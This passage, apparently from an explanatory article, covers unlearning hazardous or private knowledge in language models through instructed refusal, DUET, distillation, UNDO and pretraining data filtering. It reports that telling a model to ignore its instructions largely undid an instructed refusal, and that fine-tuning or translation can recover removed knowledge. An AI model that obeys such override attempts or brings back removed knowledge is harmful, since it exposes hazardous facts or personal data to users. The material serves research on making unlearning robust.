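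Instructing the model to withhold the facts is weaker still. In *DUET* (2026), such an instruction lowered a model's score on Harry Potter questions from 40.0 to 4.5, but a user who told the model to ignore its instructions raised the score to 37.6. DUET trains the model to imitate the instructed version, so there is no instruction to ignore, and the same attack raised the trained model's score only from 6.0 to 7.3. The refusal is harder to bypass, but Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean suggests that the knowledge may remain in the weights, since their model also learned to imitate one that lacked the knowledge.

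Their remedy is distillation. They train a student model, starting from random weights, to copy the unlearned model's predictions. The student never had the old weights, so it can learn only what it can infer from those predictions. In their tests, it resisted relearning much better than the unlearned model, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained without the unwanted data.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights $\theta$ and then repairs them by distillation. The damaged weights are

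$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to replace. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computing cost. That result comes from small models trained on languages and arithmetic, though UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

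Distillation may not fix the failure in the invented case. Lee and colleagues measured relearning but didn't test for leaks through translation or conversation. If the unlearned model still reveals facts in Hindi and the distillation text includes Hindi, the student may learn those facts. A developer should fix the known leaks before distilling, then rerun the tests on the student.

Retraining without the unwanted text is the most thorough response, and the evidence for it is now stronger, at least for hazardous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents that might teach hazardous biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text,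 more than ten times as much as models protected after training. The models could still use hazardous information in the prompt, as Shumailov and colleagues' argument predicts. No defence the team tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found filtering much easier to undo. They trained a model with about a billion weights after removing the most medical 20% of the training text. Fine-tuning on 0.10 million tokens of medical papers then brought its prediction error on such papers down to that of an unfiltered model. When they also took a gradient-ascent step on medical documents after every 50 ordinary training steps, fine-tuning needed 2.09 million tokens to do the same. This was 20 times as many, but still only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model.

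The two results contradict each other less than they appear to, because they measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning how their authors write, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of hazardous biology. The studies also used models of different sizes and removed subjects of different breadth. Together, they suggest that filtering is better at keeping specific knowledge out of a model than at keeping out a whole field.

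Filtering suits subjects that a developer can identify before training. It can't help with a deletion request that arrives after release unless the developer retrains the model. A developer who trains on text in many languages also has to check that the filter catches the subject in each language.

The remaining option is to narrow the claim. The developer in the invented case could tell customers that the model rarely answers single English questions about these facts, and publish the Hindi result. That would be accurate, and it might be enough for an internal tool that accepts only English and treats each question separately. It wouldn't satisfy someone who had asked the company to delete their personal information.
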